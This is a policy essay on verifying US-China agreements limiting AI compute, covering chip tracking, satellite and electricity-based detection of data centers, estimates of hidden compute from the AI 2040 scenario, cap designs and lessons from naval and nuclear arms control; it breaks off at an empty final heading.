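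Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET estimate reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This can show which country a chip is in, unless the chip is near a border, but not which building it is in or who is using it. In northern Virginia, a circle of that size contains dozens of data centers. A treaty that counted chips by country could work despite both limits, but one that depended on monitored facilities would still need inspectors or cameras.

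A more basic problem is that a chip proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it, and someone who extracted the key could make a device in Malaysia pass for a chip in Beijing. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by small physical differences in the hardware instead. In small-scale tests, their method recognized chips it had seen before with up to 100 percent accuracy. This is promising, but it doesn't show that the method would work on millions of chips whose owners were trying to defeat it.

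Security matters even more for a treaty than for export controls. A smuggler may have a few thousand chips and limited technical skill, but a government that wanted to cheat would have all its own chips and help from the engineers who designed them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop ideal on-chip mechanisms that could withstand capable states that feared getting caught. Less secure versions could be ready in months. Owners might then be able to retrofit existing chips within another year or two, if someone was already tracking those chips.

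Older chips are another difficulty. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia says that only its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips can produce the signed reports its tracking tool relies on. That excludes the roughly 4 million Hopper chips it had sold outside China by October 2025. Huawei's chips would need a comparable system that Americans could trust, and China would be unlikely to accept one run by Nvidia or the US government. CSET recommends that an independent organization certified by the US Commerce Department run the servers. A treaty would instead need an operator acceptable to both sides, or two sets of servers.

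Remote checks also cover only the chips that take part. An unregistered chip doesn't respond, and a registered one may stop responding because it broke down, its owner unplugged it, or someone moved it to a secret site. The timing system can't distinguish between these cases, but inspectors can use its results to decide where to go first.

### What the United States already tracks

No treaty requires anyone to declare AI chips, but American export controls contain parts of the procedure. A Commerce Department rule on remote access to advanced US chips took effect on November 16, 2026. It requires overseas data centers that serve companies in countries including China, Russia and Iran to identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). It also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia,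 Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of diversion.

Identifying users is the most useful part for a chip count. If data centers comply, the US government should get a much better figure for how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad than ChinaTalk's rough estimate. China would get that figure only if Washington shared it.

American officials also inspect some sites abroad. In June 2025, Commerce Department agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The US government says the investigation began in 2024. Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments* reports that US authorities have also hidden trackers in selected chip shipments. These methods help investigate particular suspects, but they don't provide a count of all chips.

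Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software comes closer to checking an inventory, because it verifies the identity and location of chips for export compliance. On November 30, Nvidia said it would require non-US "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, to use the software, but it hasn't said when the requirement will start. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software monitors more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia had sold about 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025, so if the number monitored is close to 100,000, the software covers less than 2 percent of them.

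The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to make companies track where their advanced AI chips are after leaving the United States, or keep checking them against an inventory. Congress has been considering the Act since May 2025. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott agreed on December 3, 2026, to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, and that his was the last approval needed. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law, though it had not by December 4.

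The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, said in March that the Act's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this, though its own tool suggests that it can track the newer chips.

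The Act may require less than its supporters hope. The version that a House committee passed in March treats signal timing and on-site audits as alternatives for the Commerce Department to choose among, and gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement. CSET would also let companies try different methods at first, but it wants one organization to be responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even after the chip changes hands. Otherwise, a chip could disappear from the records when it is resold.

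For a treaty, the larger gap is that the Act covers only chips that go abroad. It would help the US government track American chips in Malaysia, but it would not require anyone to count the chips that American companies have in the United States. Those are probably most of the chips these companies own, and they are the ones China would most want to check.

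## How much compute could stay uncounted?

China could keep between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute out of an agreed count, according to a detailed estimate in *AI 2040* (2026), the AI Futures Project's scenario about a future deal between the United States and China. One percent of the world's compute would be a much larger share of China's own stock. How much a government could hide depends heavily on the size of its sites. Satellites can pick out most AI data centers that draw 10 megawatts or more if nobody is trying to hide them, but detection gets much worse below that.

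### What a rival can see

The UN Scientific Advisory Board, among others, considers compute easier to monitor than data or algorithms. One way to test this is to compare what a rival can see of each with and without permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods along these lines, into those that need little or no access to the suspected state, those that need its approval, and those that depend on rules about the hardware itself.

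Here is roughly what a rival could learn about five targets, from the most visible to the least:

| Target | Without consent | With inspectors inside | Likely to stay unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers | Most large sites | Every declared building | Small undeclared sites |
| Chips | Approximate totals, from suppliers' sales | Number, type and serial numbers | Chips missing from sales records |
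| Training runs | Very little | Whether logged work accounts for the chips' time | Runs on undeclared chips |
| Model weights | Models that developers release | Whether the tested model is the one in use | Extra copies |
| Algorithms | Published research | Code, and what staff say in interviews | Unpublished ideas |

Satellites reveal almost nothing about training runs, because they can't show what a building's chips are doing. Koopmanschap and Barten add that the network traffic typical of training stays inside the facility.

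*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, describes how a data center could log what its chips do, then show that too little chip time is left over for a forbidden run. Suppose 10,000 chips run for 30 days, which is 7.2 million chip-hours, and the owner can account for 95 percent of them. The remaining 360,000 chip-hours are equivalent to 500 chips running all month. Inspectors would have to decide whether this much unaccounted chip time was enough to worry about.

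The log could also be false. To check it, inspectors might rerun some of the work in a data center that both sides trusted, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) *Summary* of their work adds that indirect signs such as power use are hard to rely on when the owner is trying to cheat. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful, and think states could verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort, partly by installing purpose-built verification hardware.

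Weights and algorithms are even harder to verify than compute. With secure enough chips, inspectors might confirm that the model they tested is the one a company runs, but they still wouldn't know how many other copies exist. A government would depend mostly on interviews, whistleblowers and spies to learn about secret research.

Hardware is easier to observe than training runs, weights or algorithms, but it is less clear which hardware to watch. A large building is much easier to see from outside than a chip, though sales records can include chips in buildings that nobody has found.

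### Finding sites from above

The main evidence on satellites comes from a program that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four sites below that level. Those four had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5, and 0.5 megawatts.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most 10-megawatt sites, each of which can power about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They warn that the 10-megawatt figure rests on a single analysis, which shows that detection is possible at that size but doesn't establish the smallest site that anyone could detect. Intelligence agencies may do better than open research suggests. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so it can't show where in that range the program starts to fail.

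A perfect score above 10 megawatts is hard to interpret because Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many large sites the sample contained. If the program found 20 out of 20, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If it found 100 out of 100, that upper limit would fall to about 3 percent.

They don't give a false-alarm rate either, and that could matter more in a search of a whole country. Suppose a country has 100,000 buildings worth checking, and 50 of them are undeclared data centers. A program that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the ordinary buildings would produce about 1,000 false alarms, and analysts would have to investigate them all to find the 50. Koopmanschap and Barten see satellites as a first filter, with other methods used to confirm what the satellites find.

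Smaller AI facilities are harder to detect mainly because their cooling equipment is less conspicuous. A 10-megawatt facility fits into about 2,000 square meters but needs cooling equipment that normally serves much larger buildings. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings over 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a small building with a row of towers looks odd. A 1-megawatt facility can use the same sort of equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and a 100-kilowatt facility needs only ordinary air conditioning.

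Aircraft and drones can photograph a building in finer detail and from the side, but they too capture only its exterior. They also need access to the country's airspace, which its government can refuse.

### Finding sites from their electricity use

Electricity records offer a second way to search, if the power companies cooperate. Computers that run around the clock draw a steady load, whereas most commercial buildings use much less power at night. The difficulty is that other businesses draw steady loads too, and there are more of them at smaller sizes. This table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's findings with estimates they cite of the number of data centers in the world:

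| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Appearance from above | Data centers with at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Mostly recognizable | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Hard to distinguish | 1,325 to 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | No distinctive features | 10,000 to 30,000 |

These counts date from 2023 and cover data centers of every kind. The count for 10 megawatts is probably too low, since it misses many Chinese sites and many that companies run for themselves. Other facilities also use a lot of power. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts, and smelters and paper mills run day and night as well. A power company would notice a steady 10-megawatt load but couldn't tell from the load alone that the customer was running AI, and a customer using 100 kilowatts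 would be one of millions.

Power records are still useful in combination with satellite images, because the two methods produce different errors. In the example of 100,000 buildings, suppose power records also wrongly flagged 1 percent, independently of the satellite images. Only about 10 ordinary buildings would then be flagged by both methods, compared with 1,000 by satellite images alone. But analysts who required both flags would miss more of the real sites.

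A fixed power threshold also leaves more compute uncounted each year as chips become more efficient. Efficiency has been growing about 1.6 times a year, according to an Epoch AI figure that Scher and Thiergart cite. If that continued, a 10-megawatt site that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents today could hold about 41,000 in three years and 105,000 in five. A halt on chip production would stop most of this growth, because nobody could fill the site with newer chips.

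The amount of compute a building can hold also depends on which country's chips it uses. A 10-megawatt building with the same hardware as Huawei's Horinger data center would hold fewer than 5,000 H100-equivalents. A given amount of Chinese compute built on domestic chips is therefore easier to find than the same amount of American compute.

### When a government is hiding its sites

These results all assume nobody is trying to hide compute. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. They say the range of possible outcomes is wide and this question needs more research. Much of the answer depends on what intelligence agencies can do, which the public doesn't know.

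They also suggest a limit of about a million chips for the largest hidden cluster, since others have traced the rest to an owner or probably could. That limit would hold against a smuggler but is weaker against a government. A government might persuade a known owner to help, and a record of who bought a chip doesn't prove where the chip is now.

A large hidden stock of compute would probably be spread over several sites, and each site would give investigators another chance to find some of it. If a government hid 500,000 H100-equivalents in 50 sites of 10,000, and each site independently had a 5 percent chance of discovery, the chance that all 50 stayed secret would be 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent. With five sites of 100,000, each site would need a 40 percent chance of discovery to bring the chance that all five stayed secret down to the same 8 percent.

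Real sites wouldn't be independent, because the same officials, suppliers and engineers might be involved in all of them. One informant could expose every site, and if nobody talked, they might all stay secret. Finding one site would prove that the government had cheated, but wouldn't show how much else it had hidden.

### Tracking chips or buildings

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips partly because small clusters are hard to find. A cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and 20 such clusters hold 100,000 chips. They think a state that already had the chips could probably hide each cluster. Training one model across all 20 might cost more than training it in one place, but a government could easily afford even a 30 percent increase.

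Small clusters matter for a limit on total compute even if nobody trains a large model across them, because each can run copies of a trained one. But such a limit can tolerate more error than a ban on dangerous training. If each side were allowed 5 million H100-equivalents, a missed cluster of 5,000 would be 0.1 percent of the allowance, and inspectors would need to worry only if they missed many such clusters.

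Data centers are also a poor proxy for what an AI agreement restricts. Scher and Thiergart cite a Goldman Sachs figure that more than 80 percent of data center electricity in 2024 went to computing other than AI. Inspectors who demanded to see every large data center would spend much of their time in buildings with no AI chips, some of which house classified government networks. AI chips come from fewer than 20 factories, which are much easier to watch than hundreds or thousands of data centers.

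The case for tracking chips is convincing for future production but weaker for chips that owners already have. A ledger begun in 2029 won't include a chip that went missing in 2026. Chips also get past controls. Kondi found in *Covert Compute* (2026) that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China after years of American export rules. Scher and Thiergart would monitor both chips and buildings but expect chip tracking to be more reliable. Searching for buildings is most useful at the start, when it might turn up chips missing from the records.

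### Knowing a total without knowing every site

A government can know roughly how many chips its rival has without knowing where they are. Outsiders are already in this position with the United States. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that Epoch AI has traced far more of the world's AI chips to their owners than to particular buildings. Many of the chips it hasn't located may be in ordinary data centers that nobody has catalogued, so they aren't necessarily secret.

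Epoch AI relies partly on news reports and company announcements, so its catalog of known sites is also not a fair test of how well anyone could find secret ones. The number of sites depends on how Epoch AI groups buildings. It generally counts those less than 10 kilometers apart as one data center if they have the same owner or operator.

Company announcements also need checking. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares company statements with satellite images of two sites, a data center in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and the Colossus data center in Memphis. At both sites, activity on the ground didn't fully match the announcements. Analysts can correct this kind of error well with satellite images because they already know where to look.

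Inspectors could look for hidden compute by subtracting the chips they have counted from the expected total, but they can't reliably detect a stock smaller than the error in that total. Suppose inspectors estimate from sales records that a country has 3 million chips, give or take 10 percent, and they count 2.8 million. The missing 200,000 could be in a secret data center, but the estimate could also be too high by that much, since its margin of error is 300,000 chips.

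For China, the error is currently much larger than that. Estimates of smuggled compute alone span more than a million H100-equivalents, so a secret project with several hundred thousand could fit within that range. Access to Chinese factories and company accounts would narrow it, which is one reason cooperation on records may help more than better satellites. A state with a well-documented supply chain would have less room to hide chips than one supplied by smugglers.

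### How much AI 2040 expects to miss

*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommends a plan called Plan A, under which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race to superintelligence. In one branch of the story, a secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25 percent of the world's total of about 200 million.

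The scenario's supplement on covert projects estimates how much compute China could get without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Its 80 percent interval is 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute. Its central estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the project later. The supplement assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does so competently, and that the United States competently carries out the policies that Plan A recommends.

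| Case | Share of 200 million | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the range | 0.1% | 200,000 |
| Secret project in the story | 0.25% | 500,000 |
| Central estimate | 0.75% | 1.5 million |
| High end of the range | 1.4% | 2.8 million |

The project in the story is thus a third as large as the central estimate. By ChinaTalk's estimate, the high end is as much as all the compute that Chinese companies could use at the end of 2025, including rented chips. It looks small only because, in the scenario, the world's stock of compute grows tenfold by 2029.

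*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, says that the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. It describes the remaining 1.5 percent first as a share of all existing chips and later as a share of China's. If China held 20 million of the world's 200 million chips, 1.5 percent of its own stock would be 300,000, while 1.5 percent of the world's stock would be 3 million, or 15 percent of China's stock. The supplement measures hidden compute against the world total, so the larger figure is probably the one to worry about.

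Tracing 98.5 percent would be a big improvement on what outsiders can do today, though two cooperating governments could demand customer records from chip companies, which outsiders can't do. The estimate is a judgment by a small group of forecasters, and no one has tested it in a real search. In *Plan A*, a post about further research, Larsen (2026) writes that many team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that they still have "substantial uncertainty". He thinks more work could improve the analysis a lot.

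### Could so little compute matter?

According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with 1.5 percent of the compute would need more than a decade to give its owner a decisive advantage. The reasoning starts from the "intelligence explosion", a feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research and so produce better AI systems. Larsen estimates that a tenfold cut in research compute would make this process six times slower, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

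In the scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research, which is 200 times the project's compute. If every tenfold cut in compute slowed progress sixfold, a 200-fold cut would slow it about sixtyfold, and three months of progress would take 15 years. With Larsen's interval, the range is four and a half to 30 years. These figures extrapolate far beyond the single tenfold cut that the estimate was made for.

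The result also depends on what the secret project is compared with. The world's research compute would belong to many companies, each with its own projects. If the leading company had a fifth of it, it would have 40 times as much as the secret project. The slowdown would then be about eighteenfold, and three months of progress would take the secret project a little over four years.

Critics doubt that limiting compute would slow AI so reliably. One reader of the scenario objected that 1.5 million H100-equivalents can perform at least as many operations per second as 1.5 million human brains, assuming about a thousand trillion operations per second for each brain. That estimate for the brain is very uncertain, and raw speed is useless without the right algorithm, but the comparison shows how much computing a "small" stock could do. At 32 chips per copy, even 500,000 H100s could run the team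 of 10,000 AI researchers that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

The more serious objection is that better algorithms could reduce the compute needed to build dangerous AI. In the online discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one commenter argued that researchers would probably discover and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that limits on giant data centers wouldn't prevent this. Another commenter replied that about 90 percent of progress in algorithms depends on having a lot of compute, but agreed that this was an important crux. If the first commenter is right, a count that misses 1 percent of the world's chips may miss enough to be dangerous.

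One of the scenario's defenders similarly explained that Plan A restrains algorithms more than hardware because knowledge of better algorithms, unlike extra chips, can leak to a secret project. Astral Codex Ten accepts that this gains only limited time. It argues that once university-scale hardware can train a dangerous AI, an agreement between governments that don't trust each other becomes impossible, because either could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

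Others think a secret project would struggle even without new restrictions on research. When discussing a stricter plan that would dismantle the chip supply chain, one participant in the debate put the chance that spies would discover such a project at over 70 percent. The same person pointed out that most chips may fail after about five years. A project that needed more than a decade would then outlast its chips, and tracking at the factories would make replacements hard to get. If chips can last ten years or more, chip failure would limit a secret project much less.

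## What limits would leave a stable balance between rivals?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who co-wrote *AI 2040*, has suggested that the United States and China each destroy a fraction of their chips once AI reaches an agreed level of capability. This limit would be unusually easy to check, because inspectors can confirm that a chip has been shredded, whereas they would struggle to prove that a working chip isn't being used to build more capable AI.

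Greenblatt concedes that a well-run comprehensive agreement would probably be better than destroying chips, because the chips could keep doing safety research or ordinary business. When someone suggested the START treaties as a model for his proposal, a critic replied that even very old chips can do civilian work, while surplus warheads have no economic use except as a source of uranium for power stations. The seven biggest American owners held 15.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Destroying 90 percent of them would waste about $440 billion of hardware at that year's H100 prices, though newer chips provide the same compute for less. Most of the effect would disappear within two or three years unless the agreement also restrained chip production.

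### How a small miscount grows

Each government would need to know roughly how many chips the other has. Greenblatt thinks intelligence agencies could probably estimate the total to within 5 percent, partly because he expects that nobody will seriously try to hide chips until late, so ordinary business records will exist. He thinks that is accurate enough for a basic version of the deal.

One respondent thought it would be hard to be confident about how much compute each side has. Public estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by half, and the respondent doubted that intelligence agencies would do better than independent researchers in the next few years. China and the United States might also reasonably distrust production records from each other's chip companies.

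The size of the error matters more as the cut gets deeper. Let u be the share of a country's chips that goes uncounted, and r the share of the counted chips that it keeps. The uncounted chips all survive, so:

share of the original stock that remains = r(1 − u) + u

Suppose 5 percent of the chips go uncounted. If the agreement cuts the stock to 50 percent, the country actually keeps 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.05, or 52.5 percent, which is only 5 percent more than intended. If the agreement cuts the stock to 10 percent, the country keeps 14.5 percent, which is 45 percent more than intended. In general:

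overshoot = u(1 − r) ÷ r

| Share of counted chips kept | Overshoot if 1% uncounted | If 5% uncounted | If 10% uncounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 25% | 3% | 15% | 30% |
| 10% | 9% | 45% | 90% |
| 5% | 19% | 95% | 190% |

An estimate can also be too high. Suppose the agreement requires a country with 100 chips to destroy 90 percent of an estimated 105. It has to destroy 94.5 and keeps 5.5. If a rival also has 100 chips but is estimated to have 95, it keeps 14.5. Both countries have obeyed the agreement and nobody has hidden anything, but one now has 2.6 times as many chips as the other. With a 50 percent cut, the same errors would leave them with 47.5 and 52.5.

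*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) points out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because cheating on the zero limit would shift the balance of power more. A participant in the debate over *AI 2040* made a similar point about AI chips. A secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage if the world kept its data centers, but might gain a real one if governments had dismantled the chip supply chain. The scenario has 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide, so such a project would have 0.05 percent of the total. If everyone else kept only a million, it would have about a tenth.

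### Why hidden chips help the weaker side

Suppose two rivals have 100 and 20 units of compute, and both cut their stocks by 90 percent. They end up with 10 and 2, so the ratio is still 5 to 1. If the weaker side also has 2 uncounted units, the real ratio is 10 to 4, or 2.5 to 1. Without the cuts, those 2 units would have made it 100 to 22, or about 4.5 to 1. If the stronger side had the 2 uncounted units instead, the ratio after the cuts would rise only to 6 to 1.

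The amount the weaker side would have to hide to draw level also shrinks with the cut:

hidden stock needed for parity = r × (larger stock − smaller stock)

In this example, the weaker side would need 80 hidden units with no cut, 40 after a 50 percent cut, and 8 after a 90 percent cut.

The actual stocks are further apart. A 90 percent cut from the holdings at the end of 2025 would leave the seven American companies with 1.57 million H100-equivalents and Chinese companies with 112,000 legally owned ones, a ratio of 14 to 1. But if the count missed the smuggled chips in China, which Epoch AI estimates at about 660,000 H100-equivalents, China would keep all of them and have about 770,000 in total, making the ratio 2 to 1. At the top of Epoch AI's range, 1.6 million smuggled H100-equivalents, China would have slightly more than the American companies.

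This could happen even if China didn't cheat, since its government may not know who has all the smuggled chips. An American negotiator would still have good reason to refuse a deep cut until both sides had accounted for them.

### Equal caps, fixed ratios and proportional cuts

Proportional cuts preserve whatever ratio exists at the start. Equal caps give each side the same allowance, and a fixed ratio can set the allowances anywhere in between. This table applies some examples to the holdings at the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents. The last column shows the ratio if China also had 500,000 uncounted:

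| Limit | American companies | Chinese companies | American to Chinese ratio | With 500,000 hidden in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cut by half | 7.85 | 0.56 | 14 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 |
| Both cut by 90% | 1.57 | 0.11 | 14 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 |
| Fixed ratio of 5 to 3 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.7 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| Equal caps of 1 million | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1.5 |

A proportional cut depends most on the opening count, because that count sets each side's allowance. Such a cut also gives both governments a reason to buy as many chips as they can before the count, so they can keep more afterward. With a cap, negotiators set the allowance in advance, and an error in the opening count doesn't change it. Hidden chips still matter under a cap, especially a low one. If China hid 500,000 chips, it would have a 50 percent advantage under equal caps of 1 million, but only a 5 percent advantage under equal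 caps of 10 million.

Equal caps of 1 million would require American companies to give up 94 percent of their compute and Chinese companies 11 percent. A proportional cut would take the same percentage from both, but leave China with a fourteenth as much compute as the Americans. A fixed ratio would give negotiators room to compromise, but they would have no principle for choosing the ratio.

Any of these limits would also need some tolerance for mistakes. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) find in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that states have trouble keeping rules they can break by accident. Germany and Britain at first avoided bombing each other's cities in the Second World War. Then, in August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed. If a chip treaty treated every discrepancy as a violation, a clerical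 error could cause a similar collapse. With a cap of 5 million and counts accurate to 5 percent, a state could appear to be 250,000 over the limit without having broken it.

### The naval ratio of 1922

The best-known fixed ratio comes from the Washington Naval Treaty. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and Japan 315,000 tons, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy got 175,000 tons each. The five powers scrapped ships they had built or were building and agreed to start almost no new ones for ten years, so the treaty limited both the existing stock and new production. It also defined a common unit, "standard displacement", because navies had weighed their ships differently.

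Capital ships were the exception in a period when most arms control failed. According to Coe and Vaynman, battleships are so large and take so long to build that each navy could check on the others through espionage, without inspections. The powers couldn't agree on comprehensive limits because France insisted on inspections, to be sure that Germany remained weaker, and Britain resisted them, fearing they would expose its own military weaknesses.

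The navies' relative strength depended on their bases as well as the agreed ratio. Japan accepted 60 percent partly because the treaty also stopped the United States and Britain from fortifying many of their Pacific bases, which made it harder for their larger fleets to fight near Japan. American codebreakers had also read Japan's diplomatic cables and knew it would settle for 60 percent if pressed.

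Competition then moved to smaller ships. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but didn't limit their number, so the navies built many at about that size. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Many Japanese officers resented their country's lower share. Japan demanded equality and gave notice in December 1934 that it would withdraw. It was free of the Washington limits at the end of 1936, and a new naval race followed.

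Japan, a rising power, accepted a limit of 60 percent of American tonnage in the Washington Naval Treaty and later rejected that ratio. It left openly, so better counting of ships wouldn't have saved the treaty. The Chinese companies' legal holdings of AI compute are about 7 percent of what the seven American companies own, so under a treaty that froze today's ratio, China would have to accept a much smaller share than Japan did.

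### What inspections give away

Coe and Vaynman built a mathematical model of why states so rarely limit their arms. One state might secretly arm, and the other watches it. If future gains count about as much as present ones, the first state will keep its promise when:

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that hasn't succeeded yet. S is the largest reward the deal can offer for compliance, G is what the state gains by arming successfully rather than getting caught, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain.

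Suppose the chance of success is 10 percent, the reward is worth 10, the gain is worth 50, and the attempt costs 1. The right side is 4 and the left side is 1 + 9τ, so the rival needs at least a one in three chance of detecting the attempt. If the gain doubles to 100, the right side rises to 9 and the required chance of detection to 89 percent. An agreement about something as valuable as a lead in AI could therefore need very good monitoring.

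This sets a minimum for openness, but there is also a maximum. Inspectors who visit a military base to count missiles also learn how to attack the base. If they learn too much, their government may do better by attacking, or by building up its own forces, than by keeping the deal. The two states can agree only if proving compliance takes less openness than would make the inspected state unsafe. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

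Iraq is one of the cases in "Why Arms Control Is So Rare". It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The remaining inspections were too weak to show that Iraq had given up the weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war. The paper also finds this trade-off between verification and security in nearly every Cold War arms negotiation, and estimates that the arms races it studied account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries.

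The trade-off under a limit on compute would probably be milder for the United States than for China. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safest where civilian firms own the sites and a free press reports on them, and most dangerous where the state owns the sites and keeps much else secret. Private companies own most of the large American data centers, and outsiders have already located many of them, so China would learn little new about them from a chip register. The United States would probably learn much more from a Chinese register, so applying the same procedure to both countries would create a greater security risk for China.

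Governments can avoid the trade-off by relying on their own intelligence gathering. Lamberth and Scharre note that the first agreements limiting American and Soviet nuclear missiles, SALT I and SALT II, were verified this way, as was the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. But satellites miss many small data centers, and the compute in them would matter more after a deep cut. An AI agreement without inspectors could therefore probably support only a moderate limit.

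### Vulnerability as a source of stability

Coe and Vaynman treat exposure to attack as a drawback of inspections, but some strategists think mutual exposure keeps the peace. During the Cold War, each superpower knew that it couldn't destroy the other without being destroyed in return, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty protected this balance by limiting defenses. Lamberth and Scharre explain that states may want to control missile defenses because they can provoke a costly arms race or create an incentive to strike first.

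Hendrycks and colleagues apply this thinking to AI. They call the threat of sabotage by rivals, which could range from covert cyberattacks to bombing data centers, "mutual assured AI malfunction". They argue that because each state expects sabotage, none has much to gain from a bid to dominate the world through AI. They also think the arrangement needs no treaty, and that it already describes relations between the leading AI powers because sabotage is relatively easy.

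The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objects that this deterrence has an observability problem. Rivals have to recognize a dangerous project in time to stop it, but they may not be able to tell from visible signs, such as chips and data centers, how close it is to superintelligence. They could miss an algorithmic breakthrough made on modest hardware, or attack a large but harmless project. While a nuclear power can wait for an actual attack before retaliating, a state that relies on sabotage has to act earlier, on a guess about what its rival will soon be able to do.

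A limit on compute would address part of this objection. If two governments agreed on a cap, each would at least have a clear limit to monitor, and a project that stayed under it would have some protection from a mistaken attack. The cap wouldn't help with a sudden improvement in algorithms, the case Arnold's objection fits best.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project wants governments to deliberately make their data centers vulnerable. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but an agreement between the United States and China delays it until 2040. All AI research becomes public, which lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Governments also limit how quickly new compute and robots come into use, as Buteau explains in *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*. They auction permits for this capacity and pay citizens a dividend from the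 proceeds.

Rodriguez and Cox report that under the plan, each country would regulate its own companies while everyone else could check what they were doing. There would be no world regulator. The plan's supporters put the initial cost of verification hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars, plus 0.1 to 1 percent of the price of each new data center. For a $10 billion data center, that would add $10 million to $100 million.

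Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* describes a plan to put Chinese data centers in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. Each country's chips would be in a country bordering its rival, which could destroy them if the agreement broke down. The plan's term for this military side is "mutually assured compute destruction". A government thinking of racing ahead would know it might lose the hardware it needed.

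Friedman wrote in July 2026 that this could make a crisis worse. Nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that can survive a first strike, whereas these data centers would be valuable and exposed. In a false alarm, one side might destroy or seize the other's chips before losing its own. His comparison is only partly right, because a country that lost its chips in Mongolia could still retaliate with its missiles. Its rival would therefore gain less by striking first than it would by destroying exposed missiles. The danger would be greater if the armed forces relied on those data centers for cyberattacks or air defense.

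Hidden chips also weaken mutual deterrence. If the United States and China destroyed all of each other's declared compute, the scenario's secret project of 500,000 H100-equivalents could hold most of the compute left in the two countries. The threat of mutual destruction would then deter the project's owner much less than it would deter the other side.

Another critic of the AI Futures Project's plan points out that it describes in detail how national regulators might bind companies but barely covers how the two governments would negotiate over what the regulators should allow. A government that disliked a decision would have no agreed way to contest it short of destroying the other side's compute. Adding a process for settling disputes could probably fix this, but two countries that could cripple each other's economies would need that process from the first day.

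### Would either government accept the terms?

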